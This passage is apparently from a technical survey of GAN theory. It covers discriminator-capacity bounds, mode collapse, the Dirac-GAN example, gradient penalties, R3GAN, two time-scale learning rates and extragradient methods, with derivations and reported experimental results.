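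1. Fix one discriminator. By a Chernoff bound, its average score over m random samples misses its true average by ε/4 or more with probability at most 2e^(−ε²m/8).
2. Choose a finite grid of discriminators such that every possible parameter setting lies within ε/(8L) of a grid point. The logarithm of the number of grid points is of order p log(Lp/ε).
3. Multiply the failure probability by the number of grid points. With m as large as the bound requires, the product is at most e^(−p), so a single draw of m samples almost certainly works for the whole grid.
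4. Replace any other discriminator by its nearest grid point. This changes each of the two averages by at most ε/8, so the total error is at most ε/4 + ε/8 + ε/8 = ε/2.

The chance of failure shrinks exponentially in m, and the number of discriminators grows exponentially in p, so m needs to grow only slightly faster than p. The required m does not depend on the number of modes. Giving the discriminator more real data does not help, because its capacity is the limiting factor.

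For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is already 100 million, before including the constant and the logarithm. A generator that could produce 100 million different faces would satisfy most users. The bound removes a guarantee of diversity, but it doesn't imply that trained GANs will produce few images.

*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives strong evidence that a bigger discriminator would not restore the guarantee. The result assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. Such generators are very simple functions that stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. Chen and colleagues use them to build a shallow GAN generator whose output is far from the data in Wasserstein distance,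 although no discriminator of polynomial size and slope can detect the difference. This holds with unlimited data, and even when another generator could match the data exactly.

Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, avoid the problem by restricting the generator. The discriminator then only has to separate the data from distributions that the generator can produce, rather than separate all distributions. If the data and generator distributions are both Gaussian, discriminators consisting of a single rectified linear unit (ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise) recover the Wasserstein distance up to a factor that grows with √d. For invertible generator networks, a specially designed discriminator with one extra layer is enough. In these cases, a small neural net distance rules out large-scale loss of modes. Chen and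 colleagues consider invertibility a strong assumption, and their own construction does not need it.

### An equilibrium for finite networks

Arora and colleagues also asked whether finite networks have an equilibrium. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees one, but may require the generator to randomise over infinitely many networks, which nobody can train. They proved that finitely many networks are enough if, for every point, some generator produces only samples very close to it.

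An infinite mixture can then copy the data arbitrarily closely by drawing a real sample x and using the generator that belongs to x. Against this mixture, no discriminator of limited slope does noticeably better than the constant D = ½. If T generators are drawn at random from the mixture, then by the same grid argument as before, a T of order p log(p/ε)/ε², up to constants inside the logarithm, keeps every discriminator from gaining more than ε. These T generators, used equally often, and the constant discriminator form an ε-approximate equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than ε by deviating.

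A single network can imitate the mixture by passing z through all T generators and using one additional random number to select which output to keep. It sets the other outputs to zero by feeding a large negative input to their final ReLU units. The combined generator has one more layer and needs on the order of p² parameters, again up to a logarithm and a factor of 1/ε².

The ε in this approximate equilibrium limits how much a player can gain in the objective by changing strategy, but it does not limit the distance between p_gen and p_data. Each of the T generators in the proof may produce practically one image, so the equilibrium generator can be a list of T memorised samples, like the one that fooled the discriminator above. The theorem therefore guarantees an equilibrium, but the generator need not have learned the distribution. The theorem also requires a bounded objective, which excludes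 the plain logarithm. A constant discriminator would give a generator no gradient to follow towards the solution. The theorem is compatible with Farnia and Ozdaglar's examples of GANs without a Nash equilibrium, because those concern exact equilibria and generators too limited to match the data.

Arora and colleagues trained a mixture of five DCGAN generators against five discriminators on CIFAR-10. It reached an Inception score of 7.72, compared with 7.16 for one pair and 7.34 for one pair with five times the parameters. Mixing seems to help, but a mixture of five is far too small to test the theorem.

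### Counting the images a GAN can produce

In mode collapse, the generator reproduces only part of the variety in the data. A mode is a region where the data are concentrated, such as the images of one digit. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) distinguishes generators that omit whole modes from generators that reach every mode but produce little variation within each, and notes that different remedies work for the two failures.

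*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) uses the birthday paradox to estimate how many different images a GAN can produce. Among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. In general, duplicates become likely once the sample size s is near the square root of the number of possibilities, so a GAN whose batches of s images often contain a duplicate can produce roughly s² different images. Arora and Zhang had a program select the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, then checked those pairs for near-duplicates by eye.

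On CelebA, which has about 200,000 faces, a DCGAN produced a duplicate in at least half of batches of 400. That suggests it could produce at most 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contains. (The exact birthday formula gives about 115,000.) A mixture of three generators did no better. ALI, a GAN with an additional network that maps images back to noise vectors, needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million faces. On CIFAR-10, a GAN trained with class labels needed batches of 500 to produce duplicate aeroplanes but only 50 to produce duplicate cars. This implies about 2,500 different cars, compared with 6,000 in the data set. The closest training images differed from the duplicates, so these GANs had not simply memorised their data.

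A known weakness of the test is that a generator that produced one image 10% of the time and otherwise never repeated itself would fail with batches of 20. Arora and Zhang reply that such repetition would also be a fault, which seems fair, but it means that s² measures how concentrated the output is, not strictly how many images exist. An imperfect similarity program causes the opposite error, because it misses duplicates and makes the GAN look more varied than it is.

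These figures are for the GANs of 2017. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) repeated the test with a face-recognition network in place of human inspection, and estimated that a GAN trained on 20,000 faces could produce about 60,000 distinct ones. This estimate is hard to compare with the earlier count because the two tests used different rules for deciding when faces match.

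Other researchers looked for specific things missing from GAN output. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compared the objects in real and generated pictures of churches and found too few people, cars and fences in the generated ones. The GAN left these objects out rather than drawing them badly. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) found that the large image generator BigGAN-deep had collapsed on the classes "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard", while the related BigGAN had not.

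The modes a GAN finds can be counted exactly on StackedMNIST, where each image combines three handwritten digits in three colour channels, giving 1,000 modes. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) reports that DCGAN found 99 of them, StyleGAN2 found 940, a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty found 959, and the paper's own modernised GAN found all 1,000. A GAN can evidently avoid missing whole modes on a benchmark of this size. *Imaginative Generative AI* (2026) notes that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have related deficits in variety, and attributes part of the measured gap to estimating diversity from finite samples.

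### Why modes go missing

Researchers have blamed mode dropping on the discriminator, the objective and the course of training. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) already suggested that it may result from a combination of factors.

The argument that the discriminator is responsible for missing modes rests on the bound of Arora and colleagues. Arora and Zhang tested it by training DCGANs with eight discriminator widths, and the estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off. They called this a crude first test, and a larger discriminator also changes how training proceeds. *PacGAN* (2017) supports the argument in a different way, by giving the discriminator two or more samples at once so that a single input can show a lack of variety. With this change, a DCGAN produced samples from all 1,000 StackedMNIST modes in every trial.

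An objective can also penalise missing modes too lightly. Suppose the data have two equally common modes, and one generator drops a mode completely while another covers both equally but makes half of its samples unrealistic.

| | Drops one mode | Half the samples unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p_data‖p_gen) | infinite | 0.693 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| KL(p_gen‖p_data) | 0.693 | infinite |
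| Non-saturating loss, optimal D | 0.262 | infinite |

The last row uses the result of Arjovsky and Bottou that, with an optimal discriminator, the non-saturating gradient is the gradient of KL(p_gen‖p_data) − 2·JSD. This difference equals 2·KL(m‖p_data), which is never negative and is, up to a constant factor, the divergence that Shannon and colleagues later identified. Arjovsky and Bottou had thought the minus sign looked like a fault, because it pushes the distributions apart. The divergence penalizes dropped modes far less than unrealistic samples. But its minimum is still at p_gen = p_data, so this imbalance explains missing modes only if the generator cannot fit the data or training stops early.

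Training can lose modes even when the networks and the objective are adequate. Arora and colleagues give an example with three real points spaced evenly around a circle. The generator places three points, so it could match the data exactly, and the discriminator places three bumps of high score. Suppose all the generated points start on one real point and each player in turn chooses its best reply. The discriminator puts its bumps near the other two real points, so one of them gets at least two bumps. All three generated points move there, the discriminator responds in the same way, and the cycle never ends. The generator covers only one of the three modes at any time. This happens because the players take turns, and against a fixed discriminator the generator does best by producing only what currently scores highest.

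Two experiments support this explanation for real networks. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) removed the randomness from the training procedure and found that GANs reproduced their training sets with almost no dropped modes, so the objective alone did not prevent full coverage. *(α_D, α_G)-GANs* (2023) trained each setting on StackedMNIST with 100 random seeds, and the ordinary GAN covered fewer modes as the learning rate or training time increased.

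Arjovsky and Bottou trained new discriminators against frozen generators, and within a few dozen iterations these could tell generated samples from the data almost perfectly. These results also suggest that a weak discriminator was not the main obstacle, since training would then have ended with a generator that no discriminator of that kind could tell from the data. Bai and colleagues drew on similar observations to conjecture that GANs lack diversity because training fails to optimise the objective. That is probably the best explanation for the early GANs, although a better-optimised GAN could still be limited by its discriminator.

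## Why gradient steps circle the solution, and how a gradient penalty stops them

Training can fail even when both networks can represent the solution and start close to it. The simplest example is the game

min over x of max over y of xy,

in which each player controls one number. Its only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0.

The update direction is (−y, x), which is at right angles to the line from the origin to the current point (x, y). If the steps are infinitely small, x changes at rate −y and y at rate x, so x² + y² changes at rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0. The point therefore circles the origin forever at its starting distance.

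Simultaneous steps of size h spiral away from the origin. They move (x, y) to (x − hy, y + hx), whose squared distance from the origin is (1 + h²)(x² + y²), so each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²). At h = 0.1 the factor is only 1.005, but after 1,000 steps the distance has grown about 145-fold. At h = 0.01, the same training time takes 10,000 steps, and the distance grows by 65%. A smaller step slows the growth, but the distance still grows at any fixed step size.

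In the alternating version, y moves first and x then responds to the new y. Each such round leaves x² + y² + hxy unchanged, as one can check by substitution. For h below 2, the points with a given value of this expression form an ellipse, so the run stays bounded without ever converging. At h = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle, and its longest radius exceeds its shortest by about 5%. (A look-ahead method called extragradient, covered in the next section, does converge on this game.)

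### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder and colleagues turned this game into a small GAN. All the real data sit at the point 0, the generator puts all its samples at one point θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin, D(x) = ψx. A distribution concentrated on a single point is a Dirac distribution, hence the name Dirac-GAN. The general objective from the first section becomes

L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0).

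With f(t) = t this is the xy game, and with the logistic f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)) it is the 2014 GAN game. A linear discriminator is sufficient here because its best value against each θ still gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to scaling and an added constant.

The update direction is (−ψf′(ψθ), θf′(ψθ)). If f′ is never zero, this vanishes only at θ = ψ = 0. There the Jacobian has rows (0, −f′(0)) and (f′(0), 0), so its eigenvalues satisfy λ² = −f′(0)², which gives

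λ = ±f′(0)i.

Both eigenvalues have real part zero. In continuous time this is the borderline between negative real parts, which bring nearby runs back exponentially fast, and positive ones, which drive some of them away, and the Jacobian alone does not decide it. For simultaneous steps, the condition |1 + hλ| < 1 from the first section becomes, for a pair of eigenvalues −a ± bi,

h < 2a/(a² + b²).

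At a = 0 no step size qualifies.

For the Dirac-GAN, calculating the change in θ² + ψ², the squared distance from the solution, settles the borderline case. The two contributions to this change cancel for every f and every starting point, so continuous training circles the solution. Simultaneous steps move farther from the solution unless they start there.

Suppose θ is positive. The discriminator raises ψ, which gives generated samples a higher score than real ones, and the generator responds by lowering θ. When the generator reaches the data at θ = 0, ψ is at its largest, so the generator keeps moving and θ becomes negative. Nothing in the objective lowers ψ at θ = 0, because every ψ gives the real and generated points the same score of 0. *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains that a generator already matching the data keeps moving unless the discriminator's slope is zero there.

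The non-saturating loss has the same eigenvalues. Mescheder and colleagues proved that continuous training with this loss converges, but the distance to the solution shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as long. Simultaneous steps still fail to converge at every fixed step size.

### Conditions for local stability

A year earlier, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, had proved that GAN training does converge near a solution under certain conditions. This was a surprising result, because even with a linear generator and a linear discriminator the objective can be concave in the generator's parameters, and descending a concave function normally leads away from a resting point. Their theorem describes continuous training in which both players move at once, and it has four conditions:

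- At the solution, the generator matches the data exactly and the discriminator returns a score of 0 on all of it. Any other resting points nearby have the same properties.
- f′(0) is not zero and f″(0) is negative. The logistic choice has f′(0) = 1/2 and f″(0) = −1/4.
- The average of D² over the data curves upward in every direction of the discriminator's parameters, except directions in which it stays constant. The squared size of the discriminator's update does the same in the generator's parameters.
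- Every generator close to the solution has the same support as the data, meaning that it can produce samples in exactly the same places.

Under these conditions the Jacobian has block rows (0, −Bᵀ) and (B, −Q), with the generator's parameters listed first. The generator's own block is zero because a discriminator that returns 0 everywhere gives every generator the same value. B describes how the players affect each other. Q damps the discriminator's motion and equals 2|f″(0)| times the average of ggᵀ over the data, where g is the gradient of D with respect to ψ.

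Damping only the discriminator is enough to make both players converge. An eigenvector of length 1 has a generator part u and a discriminator part w. The coupling terms cancel in the real part of its eigenvalue, which leaves −w*Qw, where w* is the conjugate transpose of w. Setting aside directions that lead to equivalent solutions, Q is positive definite, so the real part is negative unless w = 0. If w were 0, the discriminator's row of the eigenvalue equation would require Bu = 0. But every remaining change to the generator alters the discriminator's update, so u would also be 0, which is impossible for an eigenvector.

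Nagarajan and Kolter illustrated this with data and noise that are both uniform between −1 and 1, a generator G(z) = az and a discriminator D(x) = wx², where w is now a single number. The original GAN spiralled in to a = 1, w = 0, and the Wasserstein GAN orbited. This matches the eigenvalues, which are −0.05 ± 0.33i for the logistic f, with a negative real part, and ±0.67i for the Wasserstein choice f(t) = t, with no real part. The Wasserstein GAN has no friction because f″ = 0, which makes Q zero.

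In this example, a generator with a ≠ 1 covers a different interval from the data, so the same-support condition fails. A relaxed version of the theorem applies to such cases. It requires the discriminator at the solution to return 0 on samples from all nearby generators, as well as on the data. Any small change to the discriminator that keeps it at 0 on the data must also keep it at 0 on those samples.

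The Dirac-GAN breaks the same-support condition, since the generated point differs from the data point whenever θ ≠ 0. It also breaks the relaxed version, because changing ψ leaves D(0) = 0 but makes D(θ) nonzero. With the logistic f it meets the other three conditions. Its friction is zero because the derivative of D with respect to ψ is x, and x = 0 at the only data point. Nagarajan and Kolter credit Lars Mescheder with finding this example and noticing that an earlier version of their relaxed theorem lacked the condition that rules it out.

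The theorem and the counterexample are therefore consistent. Training on images probably has more in common with the Dirac-GAN than with the theorem's setting, because a slight change to the generator can move its samples off the thin sets that the data lie on or near. The discriminator can then have a steep slope pointing away from the data without worsening its objective.

### A penalty on the discriminator's slope

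Mescheder and colleagues damped the circling by penalising the discriminator's slope. Their zero-centred gradient penalty subtracts (γ/2)·E‖∇ₓD(x)‖² from the discriminator's objective, where ∇ₓD is the gradient of the score with respect to the sample and γ sets the penalty's strength. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so the penalty is (γ/2)ψ² and adds −γψ to the discriminator's update.

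The Jacobian at the solution now has rows (0, −f′(0)) and (f′(0), −γ). Its eigenvalues solve λ² + γλ + f′(0)² = 0, so

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²).

Both eigenvalues have a negative real part for every γ > 0. The run spirals inwards if γ is below 2|f′(0)| and does not rotate at or above that value. When the eigenvalues are complex, the step-size rule simplifies to h < γ/f′(0)². For the logistic GAN, with f′(0) = 1/2, the results are as follows.

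| γ | Eigenvalues | Motion near the solution | Simultaneous steps converge if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles | Never |
| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | Spirals inwards | h < 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.5, twice | No rotation | h < 4 |
| 5 | −0.05 and −4.95 | No rotation, but slow | h < 0.40 |

At γ = 0.2, the best step size is 0.4, which reduces the distance to the solution by about 2% per step. At γ = 1 and h = 2, two steps remove all of the error except higher-order terms. A much larger penalty slows convergence again. At γ = 5, the discriminator's slope stays so small that the generator hardly moves, and convergence is about as slow as at γ = 0.2.

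For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues proposed two versions of the penalty: R1, which averages the discriminator's squared slope over real samples, and R2, which averages it over generated samples. They proved that with either penalty, both simultaneous and alternating training converge to a solution if they start close enough to it and take small enough steps. The proof does not need the same-support condition, because the penalty damps any change that tilts the discriminator at a data point. It still assumes that the generator can match the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from the match.

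On four two-dimensional data sets with six network architectures, R1 and R2 gave slightly better results than training without a penalty. The unpenalised runs also converged, but to solutions of a different type, so the circling in the Dirac-GAN does not occur in every GAN without a penalty. The difference was larger on images. Without a penalty, training on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels and on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection quickly led to mode collapse, while R1 made training stable.

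### Why a target slope of 1 does not work

WGAN-GP, a 2017 version of the Wasserstein GAN, also penalises the critic's gradient, in order to limit the critic's slope without clipping its weights. The penalty is (γ/2)(‖∇ₓD‖ − 1)², evaluated at random points between real and generated samples. It is lowest when the slope is 1, whereas the critic's slope is 0 at the Dirac-GAN's solution.

With this penalty, the discriminator's update in the Dirac-GAN is θ − γψ + γ·sign(ψ). The term γ·sign(ψ) pushes the slope ψ away from 0 with the same strength however close the run is to the solution. Even very near the solution, a step of size h therefore changes ψ by about hγ, so the run cannot settle. For γ = 1 and infinitely small steps, the generated point ends up oscillating between about −1.39 and 1.39.

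The Wasserstein GAN with clipped weights also fails to converge. Clipping has no effect until |ψ| reaches its limit, so near the solution training reduces to the plain xy game. Both results assume a fixed step size and a fixed number of critic updates per generator update. Mescheder and colleagues note that keeping the critic exactly optimal might restore convergence. They acknowledge that WGAN-GP has worked well in practice, which their analysis does not explain.

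### Noise and averaging as alternatives

Instance noise, the random noise that Arjovsky and Bottou suggested adding to both real and generated samples, has nearly the same effect as a zero-centred penalty. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the Dirac-GAN's eigenvalues become

λ = f″(0)σ² ± √(f″(0)²σ⁴ − f′(0)²).

This is the penalty formula with γ = 2|f″(0)|σ², or σ²/2 for the logistic f. Noise spreads the data around 0, so a discriminator with a nonzero slope now misjudges some samples and loses by it. Noise does not help the Wasserstein choice f(t) = t, for which f″(0) = 0, but the penalty does. (Noise also stabilises the linear GANs treated later.)

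The same formula shows why thin data remain difficult even when they have some width. With σ = 0.1, the equivalent γ is 0.005, and simultaneous steps converge only if h is below 0.02. At the best step size, halving the distance to the solution takes about 55,000 steps. *The Numerics of GANs* had already found eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis for data drawn from narrow Gaussians arranged in a circle.

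*Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (Nowinowski and Krawiec, 2026) damps the generator instead. Most leading image GANs keep a running average of the generator's weights and use the averaged copy to produce the final images, but the copy doesn't affect training. In the Dirac-GAN, averaging narrows the orbit without ending it. The paper adds a term (α/2)(θ − φ)² to the generator's loss, where φ is the running average of θ, and proves that continuous training then converges locally for every α > 0.

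In the image experiments, the added term measured how much the images from the generator and its averaged copy differed. FID on face photographs fell from 3.90 to 3.15 for ProjectedGAN but rose from 2.17 to 2.27 for another GAN, StyleNAT. So a method that stops the circling in the toy model does not improve every image GAN.

### R3GAN

The penalties R1 and R2 are central to R3GAN, the modernised GAN that found all 1,000 StackedMNIST modes. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, combined both penalties with a relativistic loss,

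L(θ, ψ) = E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))],

which scores each generated sample relative to a real one. An ordinary discriminator can separate all the real samples from all the generated ones with a single boundary, and the generator can then lower its loss by moving every sample just past that boundary, often to the same place. Pairing each generated sample with a real one should make this harder, and a later section discusses what researchers have proved about the landscape of this loss.

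The relativistic loss does not stop the circling by itself. In the Dirac-GAN the real sample always scores 0, so the loss is f(ψθ), which differs from the ordinary objective only by the constant f(0). The updates are therefore identical and follow the same circle. Huang and colleagues proved that adding R1 or R2 restores local convergence for general GANs too, under nearly the same assumptions as Mescheder and colleagues, except that the discriminator may return any constant on the data because only differences in score matter.

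They then trained small networks on StackedMNIST with different combinations of loss and penalty. With both penalties, the generator covered all 1,000 modes under the relativistic loss and 693 under the ordinary loss. The Dirac-GAN cannot explain this difference, because the two losses behave identically there. With R1 alone, training diverged early under either loss, and no γ between 0.1 and 100 prevented this for the relativistic loss.

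The convergence theorem holds with R1 alone, but only for runs that start near the solution, and a new GAN starts far away. In the runs that diverged, the discriminator's slope exploded on generated samples, where R1 does not penalize it. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) had described how this can happen. In a finite training set, real and generated samples almost never coincide, so a powerful discriminator can keep their scores at least ε apart. If a generated sample comes within d of a real one, the slope somewhere between them must be at least ε/d, which grows without limit as d shrinks.

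Thanh-Tung and colleagues concluded that penalising the slope only at the samples keeps the guarantee of local convergence but does not prevent exploding gradients, and they proposed a penalty along the paths between real and generated samples. R3GAN trained stably without this penalty, using R1 and R2 together. Penalising both sets of samples may therefore be enough in practice, although no theorem guarantees that this works far from the solution.

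For image quality, Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2, an established image GAN, and changed it in stages. Each version trained on 5 million face images at 256 × 256 pixels, with networks of roughly equal size.

| Version | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| All its special features removed | 12.46 |
| Relativistic loss with R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| Modern residual networks | 9.95 |
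| Wider, grouped convolutions (final R3GAN) | 7.05 |

The new loss accounts for 0.81 of the 5.41 points between the stripped version and the final one, and the architecture for the rest. The stripped version had already trained stably on faces with R1 alone, so the failure on StackedMNIST does not occur on every data set. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made it possible to modernise the architecture. That is plausible, but the sequence doesn't include the new architecture with the old loss, so it can't confirm this. Local convergence is at most an indirect cause of the better images.

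After longer training with tuned settings, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on the same faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, it scored 2.09 with one pass through the generator, while EDM, a diffusion model, scored 2.23 with 79 passes. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested it on larger ImageNet pictures or text-to-image generation.

Other researchers have since adopted the recipe. Calculating the exact penalties takes a lot of computation because it requires differentiating through a gradient. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) instead uses finite differences on a quarter of each batch, and reports no loss of performance from using only a quarter. *AgentGarten* (2026) keeps the exact penalties but reduces the computation by freezing most of the discriminator. The recipe does not suit every task. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result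 from adapting R3GAN to fill in missing values in time series.

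## Changing the update rule: unequal speeds, look-ahead steps and feedback control

A gradient penalty stops the circling by changing the discriminator's objective. Another approach keeps the objective and changes how the two players update their parameters. The simplest such change is to let the discriminator learn faster than the generator.

### A faster discriminator

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, gave each player its own step size, b_n for the discriminator and a_n for the generator at step n:

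ψ ← ψ + b_n(v_ψ + noise),  θ ← θ + a_n(v_θ + noise).

Here v_ψ and v_θ are the two players' parts of the update direction, and the noise comes from estimating them on small batches. A slow generator barely disturbs the discriminator, which can then stay close to its best reply. The convergence proof applies a 1997 theorem by Borkar and makes five assumptions:

- The gradients change at a limited rate as the parameters change. This excludes ReLU networks.
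- Each player's step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum, and a_n/b_n shrinks to zero.
- The noise averages to zero and has bounded variance.
- For every fixed θ, the discriminator settles at a reply ψ*(θ) that varies smoothly with θ. A generator that always faces this reply settles at some θ*.
- The parameters stay bounded.

Training then converges with probability 1 to θ* and ψ*(θ*). If the attractors in the fourth assumption are only local, the parameters must enter their basins of attraction. The result also covers games that are not zero-sum, such as GAN training with the non-saturating loss. Heusel and colleagues extended it to Adam, an optimiser that averages past gradients and rescales each parameter's step, by also assuming that the average squared gradients stay constant.

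The convergence result depends mostly on the fourth assumption, which already supposes that each player converges. The Dirac-GAN violates this assumption, because the discriminator's slope grows forever when θ is fixed at any value other than 0. Heusel and colleagues suggest using weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to satisfy it. In the Dirac-GAN, weight decay on the discriminator is identical to the gradient penalty.

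The second assumption is also demanding. With a_n = 1/n and b_n = 1/n^0.6, for example, the discriminator is about 16 times as fast as the generator after 1,000 steps and 250 times as fast after a million. The theorem doesn't cover the experiments by Heusel and colleagues, which used constant step sizes, as Fiez and Ratliff (2020) point out in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*. Separate learning rates still improved training on faces, CIFAR-10, house numbers and bedrooms.

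### Training on the example function

To see what a constant speed ratio does, take the earlier example f(x, y) = −x² + 4xy − 2y², whose origin is a sequential solution but not a Nash equilibrium. If the discriminator moves k times as fast as the generator, one simultaneous step is

x ← x + h(2x − 4y),  y ← y + kh(4x − 4y).

The Jacobian has rows (2, −4) and (4k, −4k). Its eigenvalues add up to 2 − 4k and multiply to 8k. Since the product is positive, their real parts have the same sign, and they are negative exactly when k exceeds 1/2.

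| k | Eigenvalues | Motion near the origin | Simultaneous steps converge if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 ± 1.32i | Spirals outwards | Never |
| 0.5 | ±2i | Circles | Never |
| 1 | −1 ± 2.65i | Spirals inwards | h < 0.25 |
| 2 | −3 ± 2.65i | Spirals inwards | h < 0.375 |
| 10 | −2.24 and −35.8 | No rotation | h < 0.056 |

Without the discriminator, the generator would move away from the origin, because −x² falls in both directions. The discriminator's replies push it back, provided k is large enough for them to act quickly. Beyond k ≈ 2.9 the rotation disappears, and as k grows further one eigenvalue approaches −2, the convergence rate of gradient descent on φ(x) = x². A very fast discriminator therefore makes the generator behave as if it were minimising the objective after the best reply. It also lowers the limit on h, because the discriminator's own steps must not overshoot.

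So at equal speeds, gradient descent-ascent settles at a point where the generator could gain by moving alone. This can be seen as a defect if the goal is a Nash equilibrium, and several researchers have designed algorithms that converge only to Nash equilibria. The game on this function has no Nash equilibrium, so such an algorithm would have no point to converge to.

The other reading, which seems better for GANs, is that training has found the sequential solution defined by the minimax problem. The user keeps the generator and usually discards the discriminator, so it matters little whether the generator could have fooled a fixed discriminator.

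Heusel and colleagues called the limit in their theorem a local Nash equilibrium, but the example shows that this name is too strong. For fixed x the discriminator settles at y = x, and x then shrinks at rate 2x, so the fourth assumption holds and the theorem implies that training converges to the origin. In general, the theorem guarantees only convergence to a point that is stable when the discriminator responds quickly.

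### How large the ratio must be

Jin and colleagues had matched attracting points with local minimax points only in the limit of an infinitely fast discriminator. Fiez and Ratliff proved that a finite ratio of discriminator speed to generator speed is enough. Their result covers resting points where neither f_yy nor the generator's curvature after the discriminator's best reply is singular. Such a point is a strict local minimax point if and only if it attracts nearby runs at every ratio above some finite threshold. The threshold is the largest positive real eigenvalue of a matrix built from the second derivatives at that point, or zero if there is none.

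Conversely, they proved that each spurious point, a resting point that attracts training at equal speeds but is not a strict local minimax point, repels training once the ratio of speeds is large enough. One of their examples has four variables and a single resting point. At equal speeds this point attracts training, even though the discriminator is at a minimum, in one of its variables, of the objective it is supposed to maximise. Above a ratio of 2, the point repels training.

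If a game has finitely many strict local minimax points, one finite ratio stabilises them all. No single ratio works for every game, and one can compute the threshold only after finding the solution, so in practice the ratio still has to be tuned. The guarantee is also local and applies to infinitely small steps or a suitably small h.

Making the discriminator learn faster does not make the Dirac-GAN converge. If the discriminator learns k times as fast as the generator, the eigenvalues are ±f′(0)√k·i, so a larger k only makes the parameters circle the equilibrium faster. With a gradient penalty, training converges at every k, but the best k depends on the penalty's strength. For γ = 0.3 and the logistic loss, the error decays at rate 0.15 when k = 1, at 1.2 when k = 8 and at 1.07 when k = 16. Fiez and Ratliff observed that the run at k = 8 converged faster than the one at k = 16, even though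 only the run at k = 8 still rotates. On CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces, with the R1 penalty, they found that a faster discriminator can improve image quality and stability, again with a trade-off against the penalty's strength.

When the steps are small, taking several discriminator steps per generator step has nearly the same effect as raising the discriminator's learning rate. But it requires more gradient computations, which is a reason to try unequal learning rates first.

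### Looking one step ahead

On the game xy, the update direction at the current point is always slightly out of date by the time the players have moved. The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, uses the direction at the next point instead. With z for all the parameters together and v for the update direction, it takes a trial step and then returns to take the real one:

z̃ = z + h v(z),  z ← z + h v(z̃).

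Start at (1, 0) with h = 0.1. The trial step leads to (1, 0.1), where the direction is (−0.1, 1), so the real step ends at (0.99, 0.1). The squared distance from the origin has fallen from 1 to 0.9901, whereas a plain simultaneous step would have raised it to 1.01. From any starting point, one extragradient step multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − h²)² + h² = 1 − h² + h⁴,

which is below 1 whenever h is below 1. After 1,000 steps at h = 0.1, about 0.7% of the distance remains.

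The optimistic gradient method saves the second gradient computation by reusing the previous one:

z_{t+1} = z_t + 2h v(z_t) − h v(z_{t−1}).

The method uses the difference between the last two directions to predict the next difference. On xy it converges for h below about 0.58, and 1,000 steps at h = 0.1 leave 0.6% of the initial distance to the equilibrium. Extragradient needs two gradients per step, so 1,000 gradients would leave 8%.

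Both methods damp the motion only because their steps have a finite size. If extragradient covers the same training time in 10,000 steps of 0.01, 61% of the initial distance to the equilibrium remains, and with infinitely small steps the parameters circle the equilibrium as before. A gradient penalty damps the motion even in continuous time.

Zhang and colleagues derived the exact conditions under which the extragradient and optimistic methods are stable near a resting point. Extragradient with step size h converges locally if |1 + hλ + h²λ²| < 1 for every eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian. At a local Nash equilibrium no eigenvalue has a positive real part, so it is enough that every λ is nonzero and h|λ| < 1. For the optimistic method, the bound is h|λ| < 1/2 instead. These conditions allow both players to learn at the same speed and the eigenvalues to be purely imaginary, so both methods converge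 locally on the unpenalised Dirac-GAN when h is small enough.

### What fails outside convex-concave games

Every resting point of a smooth, unconstrained convex-concave game is a Nash equilibrium, so the eigenvalue condition is harmless there. At a local minimax point of a general game, the eigenvalues can lie anywhere in the complex plane, including on the side where errors grow. Looking ahead cannot fix this by itself. On the example function it shifts the threshold a little. At k = 0.45 extragradient converges with h = 0.2, although plain steps spiral away, but at k = 0.25 it fails for every h. Zhang and colleagues proved that both look-ahead methods converge to every strict local minimax point if the discriminator is fast enough and the steps are small enough. Plain gradient descent-ascent needs the same conditions.

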